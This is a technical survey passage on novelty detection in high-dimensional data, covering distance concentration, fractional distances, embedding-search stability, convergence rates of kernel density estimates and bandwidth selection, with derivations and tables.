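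They then fixed d at 100 and varied the number of relevant coordinates. In the irrelevant ones, the outlier took ordinary random values, which can mask it. The squared length gives a rough estimate of how many relevant coordinates a detector needs. Each one adds 4 to the squared length instead of the usual average of 1, an excess of 3, and the threshold for 5% false alarms is about 24 above the mean for ordinary points. Eight relevant coordinates out of 100 therefore give roughly an even chance of detection, and twenty make it almost certain. Zimek and colleagues and Hinneburg and colleagues both point out that the relevant coordinates can differ from one point to the next, which makes them difficult to find.

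Novelty is not necessarily easier to detect in data whose distances do not concentrate, because high relative variance means that normal points differ a lot from one another, which can hide a novel point as well as reveal one. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of 100 coordinates raises the standard deviation of the squared lengths from 14 to 72, so a shift of 1 in every coordinate increases the squared length by only 1.4 standard deviations on average, instead of seven. Rescaling the data by their covariance does not make this shift easier to detect, because the shared factor also moves all the coordinates of normal points together.

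Concentration makes fixed thresholds fragile. In the standard example, a detector that flags any point with no example within distance 5 would raise almost no false alarms in ten dimensions but flag nearly every normal point in 100. Zimek and colleagues note that outlier rankings can remain good even when the raw scores are hard to interpret. A threshold set on held-out normal examples uses only the ranking, so it adjusts to the change in scale.

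### Changing the distance exponent

One proposed remedy is to measure distance differently. Euclidean distance squares the coordinate differences, adds them and takes the square root. In 2001, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied what happens when another exponent p replaces the 2:

$$D_p(x, y) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

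In the Minkowski distance, an exponent of 1 gives Manhattan distance, and exponents below 1 give fractional distances. Fractional distances violate the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point can be shorter than the direct route. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend small exponents because they increase the relative contrast, $(D_{\max} - D_{\min})/D_{\min}$. In 1,000 trials with ten uniformly distributed points in 100 dimensions, Manhattan distance gave more contrast than Euclidean distance 98.2% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues also report that fractional distances improved a standard clustering method.

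Their own theorem shows how limited the gain is. For two uniformly distributed points, with distances measured from the origin, the expected relative contrast in high dimensions is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d\,(2p + 1)}}$$

The relative contrast falls as 1/√d for every exponent p. Lowering p from 2 to nearly zero multiplies the contrast by at most √5, or about 2.2, and a fivefold increase in d cancels that gain.

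Later studies disagree about whether even this gain is useful. *The concentration of fractional distances* (2007) justifies using alternative distances to counter concentration, while Durrant and Kabán cite it as observing that such techniques can do harm if used carelessly. In *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse*, Mirkes and Allohibi (2020) confirmed that fractional distances have more contrast than Euclidean distance, but found that the difference shrinks as the dimension grows. More contrast did not mean better nearest-neighbour classification, and the worst-performing exponent varied between databases. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) describes the experimental results as mixed and argues that experiments alone cannot settle the question.

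The standard example shows why contrast is a poor guide for novelty detection. Suppose a detector scores a point by the sum of $|x_i|^p$ over 100 coordinates. The table gives the relative spread of normal points' lengths, measured with exponent p, and how far two kinds of novel point score above the normal points' mean, in standard deviations.

| Exponent p | Relative spread of normal lengths | Excess: one coordinate equal to 4 | Excess: shift of 1 in every coordinate |
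|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 2.6 | 7.1 |

The exponent 0.5 gives the widest spread but the weakest signal for both kinds of novelty. A small exponent reduces the influence of large differences, so it suppresses the coordinate that makes the first point unusual. Large exponents emphasise that coordinate but also make the score more sensitive to extreme values in normal data. The best exponent depends on how novel points differ from normal ones, which relative contrast does not measure because it is calculated from normal points alone.

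### Distances between neural embeddings

Neural networks can turn a text or an image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that similar items have embeddings that lie close together. Search engines routinely look for the nearest neighbours of embeddings, apparently with success. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2026) ask why concentration does not prevent this. They call a search problem stable if the ratio of farthest to nearest distance does not tend to one as the dimension grows, and use relative variance to test for this.

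Their measurements on real embeddings show considerable contrast. ColBERT, a text-retrieval model, represents each text by a set of vectors. Across five data sets, the lowest ratio of farthest to nearest distance for any query vector ranged from 1.91 to 2.59. For SPLADE, whose vectors have 30,522 coordinates, most of them zero, the average ratio ranged from 2.40 to 4.73. In the standard example with 10,000 points, the ratio falls below 1.2 at 768 dimensions. These comparisons are rough, because the ratio also depends on the number of points, but they suggest that the embeddings' coordinates are far from independent. Each model has a fixed number of dimensions, though, so measurements on it cannot establish the ratio's limit as d grows.

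Lakshman and colleagues also show that the stability of the search depends on the method of combining distances. In one simulation, every document contained pairs of opposite vectors. Averaging all the distances between query and document vectors cancelled the differences between documents and made the search unstable. The search remained stable with the Chamfer distance, which adds up the distances from each query vector to its nearest document vector.

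Their theorem for sparse vectors is less convincing. It assumes that a query and a document share important coordinates with at least some fixed positive probability, and that any given coordinate is important with probability at most τ/d, for a constant τ. If the query and document are drawn independently, as the proof requires, the second assumption implies that the probability that they share any important coordinate is at most τ²/d. This tends to zero as d grows, so the two assumptions cannot both hold in high dimensions. The measured ratios for SPLADE are better evidence than the theorem.

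Stability can affect search. Lakshman and colleagues used a million vectors to test two fast search methods that avoid comparing a query with every stored vector. When the coordinates were independent Gaussians, the methods found fewer of the true ten nearest neighbours as the dimension grew, with a drop already present at 32 dimensions. When the vectors belonged to five clusters, performance held up. The losses come from skipping comparisons, so a detector that calculates the distance to every example still finds the correct nearest neighbour.

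A stable search can still be uninformative. Lakshman and colleagues prove that a search can become stable if the distance includes a large enough penalty for items that fail a filter, such as products without free shipping. The penalty separates items that pass from items that fail, but the distances among those that pass stay as concentrated as before.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, June 2026) gives a more pessimistic account. Its experiments used 500 random points in up to 10,000 dimensions, drawn from seven kinds of distribution. As the dimension grew, the distances concentrated and small disturbances to the points changed the list of nearest neighbours more often. Retrieval success also fell in a simplified imitation of a system that looks up documents before a language model answers. Lopez Fune concludes that concentration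 could contribute to poorly supported answers.

The experiments used no real embeddings, so they are weak evidence about how real embeddings behave. All the coordinates were independent, the simplest case in which Beyer and colleagues had already proved that distances concentrate. Results from seven distributions show that the shape of each coordinate's distribution matters little, but the experiments did not test the effect of correlations between coordinates. Lopez Fune acknowledges that semantic structure in real embeddings may weaken or strengthen the effects, yet still describes them as intrinsic to high-dimensional representation spaces. Durrant and Kabán's results contradict that description, since a factor shared by enough coordinates prevents concentration in any number of dimensions. A more direct test would shuffle the values of each coordinate of real embeddings separately across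 items. This keeps the distribution of every coordinate but destroys the correlations, so any contrast lost must have come from them.

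## How fast kernel density estimates improve with more data

A real detector has to estimate the density, and in high dimensions a kernel density estimate improves very slowly as examples accumulate. A short calculation gives the rate, and a separate argument shows that no other estimator can improve faster unless the data meet further conditions.

### Bias, variance and the best bandwidth

For an estimate made with Gaussian bumps of width h, the mean squared error at a fixed point x is the average of $(\hat{p}(x) - p(x))^2$ over all the samples that could have arisen. It equals the squared bias plus the variance. The bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true density, and the variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. Both can be derived from the formula for the estimate.

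1. On average, the estimate equals the true density blurred by one bump, $\int K(u)\, p(x + hu)\, du$.
2. Close to x, the density p(x + hu) equals p(x) plus a slope term proportional to h and a curvature term proportional to h². The bump is symmetric, so the slope terms on opposite sides cancel. The curvature term leaves a bias of about $\frac{h^2}{2} \nabla^2 p(x)$, where $\nabla^2 p(x)$ is the sum of the second derivatives in the d directions. The squared bias is therefore of order $h^4$.
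3. The estimate averages n independent terms, $h^{-d} K((x - X_i)/h)$. An example lands under the bump with probability of order $h^d$, and its term is then of order $h^{-d}$. Otherwise the term is close to zero. The mean square of a term is therefore of order $h^d \times h^{-2d} = h^{-d}$, and averaging n terms gives a variance of order $1/(n h^d)$.

The mean squared error is then approximately

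$$A h^4 + \frac{B}{n h^d}$$

where A and B depend on the density and the kernel but not on n or h. Halving h divides the squared bias by 16 but multiplies the variance by $2^d$, which is 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten. The sum is smallest at

$$h = \left(\frac{dB}{4An}\right)^{1/(d+4)}$$

Substituting this value makes both terms proportional to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Chen obtains the same two terms for the error integrated over all x. The tutorial gives the rate as $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, but that is the rate for the square root of the error.

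The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the typical error. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it has the same units as the density.

| Dimensions d | Mean squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-0.80}$ | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 5 | $n^{-0.44}$ | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 10 | $n^{-0.29}$ | 11 times | 128 times |
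| 50 | $n^{-0.07}$ | 11,600 times | 134 million times |

In 50 dimensions, a hundred times as much data reduces the mean squared error by only 29%. If the shape of the density were known and only a few parameters, such as its mean, had to be estimated, the mean squared error would fall as 1/n, so doubling the data would halve it in any dimension.

At the best h, the variance is 4/d times the squared bias, so in high dimensions most of the error is bias. The bumps have to be wide to cover any examples, and wide bumps blur the density.

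Smoother densities allow a faster rate. Suppose the density has β derivatives that stay within a fixed bound. A suitable kernel then cancels every term of the expansion below order β, so the squared bias is of order $h^{2\beta}$. The same balancing gives a mean squared error of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}$$

which is the earlier rate when β = 2. For β above 2, the kernel has to take negative values in places, and the estimated density can then be negative too. McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, notes that replacing the negative estimates with zero removes this problem without affecting the results.

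### Why no other estimator improves faster

No method can improve on the worst-case error of kernel estimates by more than a constant factor. To define this error, statisticians take a class of densities, such as all those with a given smoothness β, and judge each estimator by its error on the density in the class that it estimates worst. The minimax rate is the rate at which this worst-case error shrinks for the best possible estimator. For densities of smoothness β it is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the same as the rate for kernel estimates.

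The proof builds a large family of densities that n examples cannot tell apart.

1. Start from a smooth density on a cube and cut the cube into $m^d$ cells with sides of length 1/m.
2. In each cell, either leave the density alone or add a small bump that raises it on one side and lowers it equally on the other. The total probability stays at one. There are $2^{m^d}$ ways to make these choices. The bump can be at most about $m^{-\beta}$ high, because a higher one of the same width would break the smoothness condition.
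3. A cell holds about $n/m^d$ examples. The bump moves a share of about $m^{-\beta}$ of them from one side to the other, while chance alone changes the split by a share of about $\sqrt{m^d/n}$. If n is below about $m^{2\beta+d}$, the effect of chance is larger, so the examples give little evidence of whether a cell has a bump.
4. Choose $m = n^{1/(2\beta+d)}$, the point where the two effects are equal. For some densities in the family, any estimator will be wrong in a substantial share of the cells, by about $m^{-\beta}$ in each. Its mean squared error is then at least of order $m^{-2\beta}$, which is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

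If we ignore constants, 10,000 examples and β = 2 give about six cells in one dimension, with about 1,600 examples each. A bump can go undetected only if it changes the density by about 2.5% or less. In ten dimensions, halving each axis gives 1,024 cells with about ten examples each. The number of examples in such a cell varies by about a third by chance, so bumps of 25% are hard to detect, and each cell may or may not contain one.

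McDonald's version starts from a Gaussian and keeps at least $e^{m^d/8}$ members of the family, chosen so that any two differ in at least an eighth of the cells. The proof then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples distinguish two distributions, to show that these members are too similar for n examples to identify the right one. The argument doesn't depend on the estimator, so it applies equally to histograms, nearest-neighbour estimates and neural networks, as long as the class of densities stays the same.

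### Dimensions that increase with the data

These rates describe what happens when d stays fixed and n grows. McDonald also lets d grow with n, as it does when a larger study records more variables. The typical error is then of order

$$\left(\frac{d^d}{n^\beta}\right)^{1/(2\beta+d)}$$

When $d$ is fixed, the factor $d^d$ is a constant and does not affect the rate of convergence. When $d$ grows with $n$, the error still goes to zero if $d$ grows more slowly than $\beta \log n / W(\beta \log n)$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $u e^u$. Since $W(\beta \log n)$ grows roughly like $\log \log n$, this bound on $d$ grows roughly like $\log n / \log \log n$, which is only slightly slower than $\log n$.

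The expression $\beta \log n / W(\beta \log n)$ is the value of d at which $d^d$ equals $n^\beta$. For β = 2, this is 8.6 with 10,000 examples, 11.4 with a million and 18.8 with a trillion. The unknown constants could move these limits, so they are not sharp, but they show that extra data helps little.

McDonald uses brain imaging as one motivating example. A scan can have about 30,000 small volumes, which researchers average into 20 to 200 regions. They then assume that the regional values are jointly Gaussian, which an estimated density could test. But even with 20 regions, $n^2$ exceeds $20^{20} \approx 10^{26}$ only with more than $10^{13}$ scans. With 1,000 scans, the density would need a smoothness of about 9 for the bound to be informative.

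The result that d may grow almost as fast as log n comes from the upper bound on the kernel estimate's error. The matching lower bound requires n to exceed a threshold that grows at least as fast as $e^{cd^2}$ for some constant c, so it strictly covers only dimensions up to about $\sqrt{\log n}$. McDonald attributes the threshold to the proof technique. That may well be right, but the theorem as stated does not rule out a better estimator when d is close to log n.

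### Sample sizes for a Gaussian

Convergence rates alone don't determine how many examples a given accuracy takes. Silverman's book tabulates the sample sizes needed to estimate a standard Gaussian's density at its centre with a relative mean squared error of 0.1. They rise from 4 examples in one dimension to about 842,000 in ten. The relative mean squared error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the true density, so the typical error is the square root of 0.1, or about 32%, rather than the 10% people often quote.

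For Gaussian bumps, the relative mean squared error at the centre has an exact formula:

$$\left(1 - (1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(h^2(2+h^2)\right)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right]$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Choosing the best h for each n reproduces Silverman's figures of 4 and 842,000. The table gives the results and the number of examples needed for a typical error that really is 10%.

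| Dimensions d | Examples for a typical error of 32% | Examples for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 157 |
| 2 | 19 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 67 | 5,860 |
| 5 | 768 | 217,000 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 5.8 billion |

In twenty dimensions, even the looser criterion takes about $2 \times 10^{13}$ examples.

However, the density is unusually hard to estimate at the centre. It curves downwards in every direction there, so blurring lowers it a lot. At the best h for ten dimensions and 842,000 examples, the average estimate is 28% too low. Typical normal points in ten dimensions lie about √10 from the centre, where the curvature along the radius and the curvature across it almost cancel, so the bumps can be much wider without causing much bias. At that distance, the same calculation shows that about 7,400 examples are enough for a typical error of 32%, less than a hundredth of the number needed at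 the centre. Silverman's table is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a detector needs.

### Slow estimation does not always mean poor detection

A detector can work with inaccurate density estimates because it only has to put points on the correct side of a threshold. Even large errors in the estimates can leave the order of the points unchanged.

In the standard example, the true density is Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. With Gaussian kernels of width h, the average estimate is also a Gaussian density, but with variance 1 + h² in each coordinate. Both densities fall steadily with distance from the origin, so they rank all points identically. The bias therefore does not affect the ranking, even though it accounts for most of the estimation error in high dimensions.

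Suppose d = 100 and h = 10, so that every bump covers all the data. At a typical normal point, the estimate is too low by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{78}$. Yet with 10,000 examples, the detector performs almost as well as one that uses the exact density, because it ranks points almost exactly by their distance from the sample mean, which is only about 0.1 from the origin. Measuring from the sample mean instead of the origin typically changes a normal point's squared distance by about 0.2, while the squared distances of normal points have a spread of 14.

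This success depends on the shape of the data. If the normal examples form two separate clusters, bumps this wide give the highest density to the empty space midway between them. An estimate then has to be accurate enough to find the gap, which takes a lot of data in many dimensions because the error shrinks so slowly.

Even when an estimate changes the order of some points, errors matter only for points near the threshold. If every estimated density is within a factor of 1.5 of the true one, a point can land on the wrong side of the threshold only if its true density is within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold. In the standard example with ten dimensions and 5% false alarms, about 2.5% of normal points are that close.

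A similar distinction exists for prediction from labelled examples. In *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, Chen and Shah (2018) show that predicting a number from nearby examples requires the underlying function to be smooth, but for choosing between two classes, it is enough that new points rarely fall near the boundary between them. They acknowledge that both conditions are hard to check on real data, which makes it difficult to turn the theory into a required number of examples. Their theorems do not carry over directly to novelty detection, because a novelty detector has no labelled novelties.

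The minimax rate describes the hardest densities in a class. The densities in the proof have independent bumps in every cell, which few natural processes would produce. A slow minimax rate means that smoothness alone cannot guarantee good estimates, but the estimates for a particular data set may still be good.

The opposite danger is that the usual error measures give little weight to the regions where a detector makes its decisions. In ten dimensions, the density at the threshold for 5% false alarms is about 9,400 times lower than at the peak, so for the same h, the variance relative to the squared density is roughly 9,400 times higher there. An estimate that was correct up to the threshold and zero beyond it would have less than a ten-thousandth of the integrated squared error of an estimate that was zero everywhere. But it would give every point beyond the threshold the same score, so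 it could not distinguish a typical normal point in the tail from an extreme outlier.

More data also cannot help when even the exact density fails to identify a novel point, as usually happens when only one of the point's 100 coordinates is unusual.

### Assumptions that restore fast rates

The lower bound applies to the class of all densities of a given smoothness. Narrower classes can have much faster rates, and recent work has found several. The simplest way to narrow the class is to require more smoothness. Halving the typical error takes $2^{2+d/\beta}$ times as much data, a factor that depends only on the ratio of d to β. The factor is therefore the same for a density in 50 dimensions with β = 10 as for one in ten dimensions with β = 2. To keep that ratio in 500 dimensions, the density would need 100 well-behaved derivatives, and no realistic sample could confirm that it has them.

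Another restriction is that the density varies with only r of the d coordinates. Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021), in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, use a separate bandwidth h_j for each coordinate j. The variance is then of order 1/(n h_1 ⋯ h_d), but only the r relevant coordinates contribute bias. The other bandwidths can therefore stay wide without adding bias, and r replaces d in the rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm finds the relevant coordinates by checking whether the estimate responds to small changes in each bandwidth. The assumption is strong because the density must be flat in all the other directions near the point of interest, and a Gaussian, for example, has no such directions except at special points.

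Data near a curve or surface of low dimension also allow faster rates. Data that fill all d dimensions can still have useful structure if the coordinates depend directly on one another only in small groups. A graph with one node for each coordinate describes this structure. If removing a set of nodes C disconnects the nodes in A from those in B, the coordinates in A are independent of those in B once the values in C are known. In a chain, for example, each measurement depends on the past only through the previous one.

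*Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) shows that a property of the graph called resilience can replace d. The resilience r is the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every node, when each round removes one node from every remaining connected piece of the graph. A chain of seven nodes takes three rounds. Removing the middle node leaves two chains of three, removing their middle nodes leaves four single nodes, and the last round removes those. A chain of 100 nodes takes seven rounds.

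The result assumes that the density is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, which roughly corresponds to β = 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed for an error of ε is then proportional to $r d^{r/2+1}/\varepsilon^{r+2}$, where r is the resilience, instead of $d^d/\varepsilon^{d+2}$. The error is the total variation distance, which measures how much the probabilities assigned to regions can differ. This requires far fewer examples, but still too many to be practical. For a chain of 100 coordinates, $r d^{r/2+1}$ is 7 billion. For images, where each pixel is connected to its immediate neighbours, the resilience grows like the square root of the number of pixels. The bound on r for an image of 31 by 31 pixels is 128, so the guaranteed rate is still extremely slow.

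*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) gets a better result by also assuming that the density is positive everywhere. The rate then depends on r, the size of the largest clique (a group of nodes that are all connected to one another), instead of on resilience. The best possible error is of order $n^{-1/(r+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The estimator that reaches this rate is too slow to run, but a neural network trained to minimise squared error achieves $n^{-1/(r+4)}$ if the graph is known.

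For images, the paper proposes a graph that connects pixels up to two steps apart, including diagonally, so the largest clique is a block of nine pixels. The theorem then gives a rate of $n^{-1/13}$, regardless of the size of the image. The paper's corollary gives $n^{-1/9}$, which leaves out the 4 in the theorem's exponent. At the theorem's rate, halving the error still takes 8,192 times as much data.

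The evidence that images meet the assumption is suggestive at best. Vandermeulen and colleagues plotted the brightness of pairs of pixels in 100 small photographs and found that pixels four or five steps apart were almost uncorrelated once the value of a pixel next to one of them was fixed. But a lack of correlation between pairs does not establish independence, and the theory requires whole groups of pixels to be independent. A hidden factor can also remove the independence the theory needs. In Durrant and Kabán's model, one hidden factor influences every coordinate, so the recorded coordinates all depend on one another directly. The graph then has no missing connections, and the theory gives no improvement. If the factor were recorded as an extra coordinate, the graph would become a star with a resilience of two.

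Several other results concern densities built from functions of a few coordinates each. *A supervised deep learning method for nonparametric density estimation* (2023) turns density estimation into a regression problem and proves fast rates for neural networks when the density has this compositional structure. *CINDES* (Dai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a classification problem by training a network to distinguish real points from artificial ones spread evenly over the space. If the network gives a point a probability q of being real, the estimated density is proportional to q/(1 − q). When the coordinates are independent and each has smoothness β, the error falls as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ in any number of dimensions, even if the network's design does not assume independence.

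But the classification method can run into the empty-space problem. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, artificial points spread evenly over a cube from −4 to 4 have a squared length of about 533, compared with 100 for real points, and the two groups hardly overlap. A network can separate them almost perfectly while learning very little about which real points are more typical.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them, can also benefit from structure in the density. *Nonparametric estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) proves that they reach the minimax rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for densities that are products of smooth functions of a few coordinates. *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) obtains an error of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d^*)}$ with a standard network when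 the logarithm of the density is a sum of terms that each depend on at most $d^*$ coordinates. The proof is difficult because adding noise destroys the product structure, so the network has to learn functions without it.

The table compares these assumptions for d = 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. "Error" means the typical error at a point in the first three rows and the total variation distance in the others.

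| Assumption about the density | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness β = 2 only | $n^{-1/52}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ times |
| Smoothness β = 50 only | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| β = 2, varies with 3 coordinates | $n^{-2/7}$ | 11 times |
| Lipschitz, coordinates form a chain | $n^{-1/9}$ | 512 times |
| The same chain, density positive, neural network | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
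| Log density is a sum of terms with 2 coordinates each, β = 2 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |

Some of these assumptions fit novelty detection badly. If a density is continuous and positive on a closed cube, it stays above some positive constant there, so normal points can occur anywhere in the cube. The same is true of a density with a smooth, finite logarithm. Both conditions rule out regions where normal points never occur, which is where novelties should be easiest to recognise.

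The fast rates also apply to the error over the whole distribution. A total variation error of 5% means that the estimated and true probabilities of any region differ by at most 5 percentage points. All of that error could fall in the region that holds the 5% of normal points with the lowest density. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate must find that region's boundary, so it needs an error well below 5%.

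## Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth h controls the trade-off between bias and variance in a kernel density estimate. In a novelty detector, h also determines what the score measures, so the same formula gives a different detector when h is very small than when it is very large.

### The two limits

With Gaussian bumps, the estimated density at a new point x is proportional to

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i^2/(2h^2)}$$

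where $r_i$ is the distance from x to example i. The largest term belongs to the nearest example, at distance $r_{\min}$. The sum is at least as large as this term and at most n times as large, so

$$r_{\min}^2 - 2h^2 \ln n \;\le\; -2h^2 \ln S(x) \;\le\; r_{\min}^2$$

As h goes to zero, the two bounds meet, and ranking points by density becomes ranking them by distance to the nearest example. Two points are certain to keep their nearest-neighbour order if their squared distances to the nearest example differ by more than 2h² ln n, which is 18.4h² for 10,000 examples.

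When h is large, every exponent is small, and $e^{-t}$ is close to 1 − t. The sum is then about

$$S(x) \approx n - \frac{1}{2h^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2 = n - \frac{n}{2h^2}\left(\lVert x - \bar{X} \rVert^2 + s^2\right)$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the mean of the examples and s² is their average squared distance from it. Only the distance from x to the mean depends on x, so the detector ranks points by that distance alone and ignores the shape of the data.

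The examples at 1, 2, 3 and 6 show the change on a small scale. With h = 1, the estimated density is higher at 6 than at 4.5. Once h exceeds about 1.2, the order reverses because 4.5 is closer to the mean of 3.

Neither limit is better for all data. The table gives rough calculations for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with a threshold that allows 5% false alarms.

| Normal examples | Novel points | Missed with very large h | Missed with very small h |
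|---|---|---|---|
| One standard Gaussian | Shifted by 0.7 in every coordinate | About 10% | About 15% |
| Two Gaussian clusters with centres 20 apart | Scattered around the midpoint | 100% | Under 1% |

For a single Gaussian, distance from the mean ranks points by novelty almost perfectly, while distance to the nearest example also depends on where the examples happen to lie. With two clusters, the mean falls in the gap between them, so distance from the mean gives points in the gap low novelty scores.

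### Rules based on a reference distribution

The oldest selectors need only the number of examples and the spread of the data. Scott's rule sets the width in coordinate j to

$$h_j = \sigma_j\, n^{-1/(d+4)}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that coordinate. Silverman's rule multiplies this by $(4/(d+2))^{1/(d+4)}$, a factor that stays between 0.92 and 1.06 in any dimension.

Silverman's factor comes from minimising the integrated squared error, the squared difference between the estimated and true densities added up over the whole space. For Gaussian bumps and large n, the best width is

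$$h = \left(\frac{d}{(4\pi)^{d/2}\, n\, R}\right)^{1/(d+4)}, \qquad R = \int \left(\nabla^2 p(x)\right)^2 dx$$

Chen prints a 4 in place of the d in the numerator, which is correct only in four dimensions. R measures how sharply the density curves, and it is not known in advance. Silverman's rule uses the value R would have if the density were Gaussian. Plug-in rules estimate R from the data with a preliminary kernel estimate, which needs its own bandwidth.

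The Gaussian assumption makes the bumps too wide when the data have several clusters, because the distance between clusters increases the standard deviation used in the rule. Suppose 10,000 examples on a line form two equal clusters centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is 5.1, so Silverman's rule gives h = 0.86, but the formula with the correct R gives 0.19.

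Comparisons between bandwidth selectors are most thorough in one dimension. Thornton (2026) tested seven methods on fifteen standard densities in *Kernel Density Estimation by Spectral Decomposition*. A plug-in rule performed best with 100 examples, and two of Thornton's own estimators, which smooth each frequency separately, performed best with 5,000. Thornton also found that a widely used software library computed the plug-in rule incorrectly. On 5,000 draws from a standard Gaussian, the library returned a bandwidth of 0.075, while the correct calculation gives 0.198.

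As d grows, the exponent 1/(d + 4) goes to zero, and both reference rules approach a bandwidth of one standard deviation. For 10,000 examples with unit variance, Silverman's rule gives 0.17 in one dimension, 0.48 in ten, 0.89 in 100 and 0.99 in 1,000. With a million examples, the value in 100 dimensions is still 0.85. The same exponent makes plug-in rules less useful, because h becomes less sensitive to R. A tenfold error in R changes h by 58% in one dimension but by only 2% in 100.

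### Cross-validation

Cross-validation tests each candidate h on examples that did not help build the estimate. The least-squares version starts from the integrated squared error, which expands into $\int \hat{p}^2 - 2\int \hat{p}\,p + \int p^2$. The last term does not depend on h. The middle one is twice the average of the estimate over new normal points, which the examples themselves can supply if each is left out in turn. The selector therefore minimises

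$$\mathrm{LSCV}(h) = \int \hat{p}(x)^2\, dx - \frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_{-i}(X_i)$$

where $\hat{p}_{-i}$ is the estimate built without example i. *Data-driven density derivative estimation, with applications to nonparametric clustering and bump hunting* (2012) credits the method to Rudemo in 1982 and Bowman in 1984.

*Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (Alejandre, Bielza and Larrañaga, 2025) reports that least-squares cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the expected error and takes little computation. However, the bandwidth it selects varies a lot from sample to sample and tends to be too small. The criterion also often has several local minima, where the search can get stuck. Smoothed cross-validation and modern plug-in rules give more stable results but need several rounds of optimisation.

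Alejandre and colleagues compared these selectors in networks of 5, 10 and 15 variables, where each kernel estimate covers only one variable and those that directly influence it. They ran the two steadier methods with only 200 and 2,000 examples, because larger samples took too much computation. The Gaussian reference rule stopped improving as the data grew, and least-squares cross-validation generally beat it on large samples. The networks keep each estimate low-dimensional, so the results don't show how the selectors would perform when one estimate covers 100 dimensions.

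Squared error becomes a poor criterion in high dimensions. It gives most weight to places where the density is high, even if hardly any points fall there. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, most of the integral of the squared density comes from points about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 7.1, from the origin. Fewer than one normal point in 100,000 comes that close. A bandwidth chosen to minimise squared error therefore suits a region where the detector will almost never score a normal point.

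Likelihood cross-validation avoids this problem. It maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \hat{p}_{-i}(X_i)$$

so it judges the estimate where normal points actually fall. Leaving out each example is essential. Otherwise, as Alejandre and colleagues note, the likelihood goes to infinity as h goes to zero, because every example sits at the peak of its own bump. Apart from a constant, the criterion estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\int p \ln(p/\hat{p})$, which measures how far the logarithm of the estimate falls short of the true one at an average normal point.

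Its weakness is that isolated examples can dominate it. An example at distance r from its nearest neighbour contributes roughly −r²/(2h²), a very large penalty for an isolated example unless h is also large. With examples at 1, 2 and 3, the method gives h ≈ 1.25. Adding the example at 6 raises h to about 2.45, which blurs the structure among the other three. A detector trained on data with a few undetected faults can lose sensitivity this way.

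### Different widths for different directions and places

A single h gives round bumps. A full bandwidth matrix lets the bumps stretch and tilt, for example along a line where two correlated measurements rise together. It has $d(d+1)/2$ parameters to choose, which is 5,050 in 100 dimensions and 307,720 for an image of 784 pixels. A diagonal matrix, with a separate width for each coordinate, has d parameters. *On multivariate associated kernels for smoothing general density functions* (2015) suggests that a matrix with a fixed shape taken from the data, scaled by one free parameter, may be a good compromise above two dimensions. Using the covariance matrix as that shape is the same as rescaling the data by their covariance and then choosing a single h.

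The width can also vary from place to place, with narrow bumps where examples are dense and wide ones where they are sparse. Chen describes two versions. In the balloon estimator, the width depends on the new point:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n\, h(x)^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h(x)}\right)$$

The nearest-neighbour estimate uses a flat bump and sets h(x) to the distance from x to its k-th nearest example. In the sample smoothing estimator, each example has its own width $h_i$, usually inversely proportional to the square root of a preliminary density estimate there. Thornton found that this rule worked best of all on 2,000 examples from a density with one sharp spike, but failed on densities with many narrow peaks.

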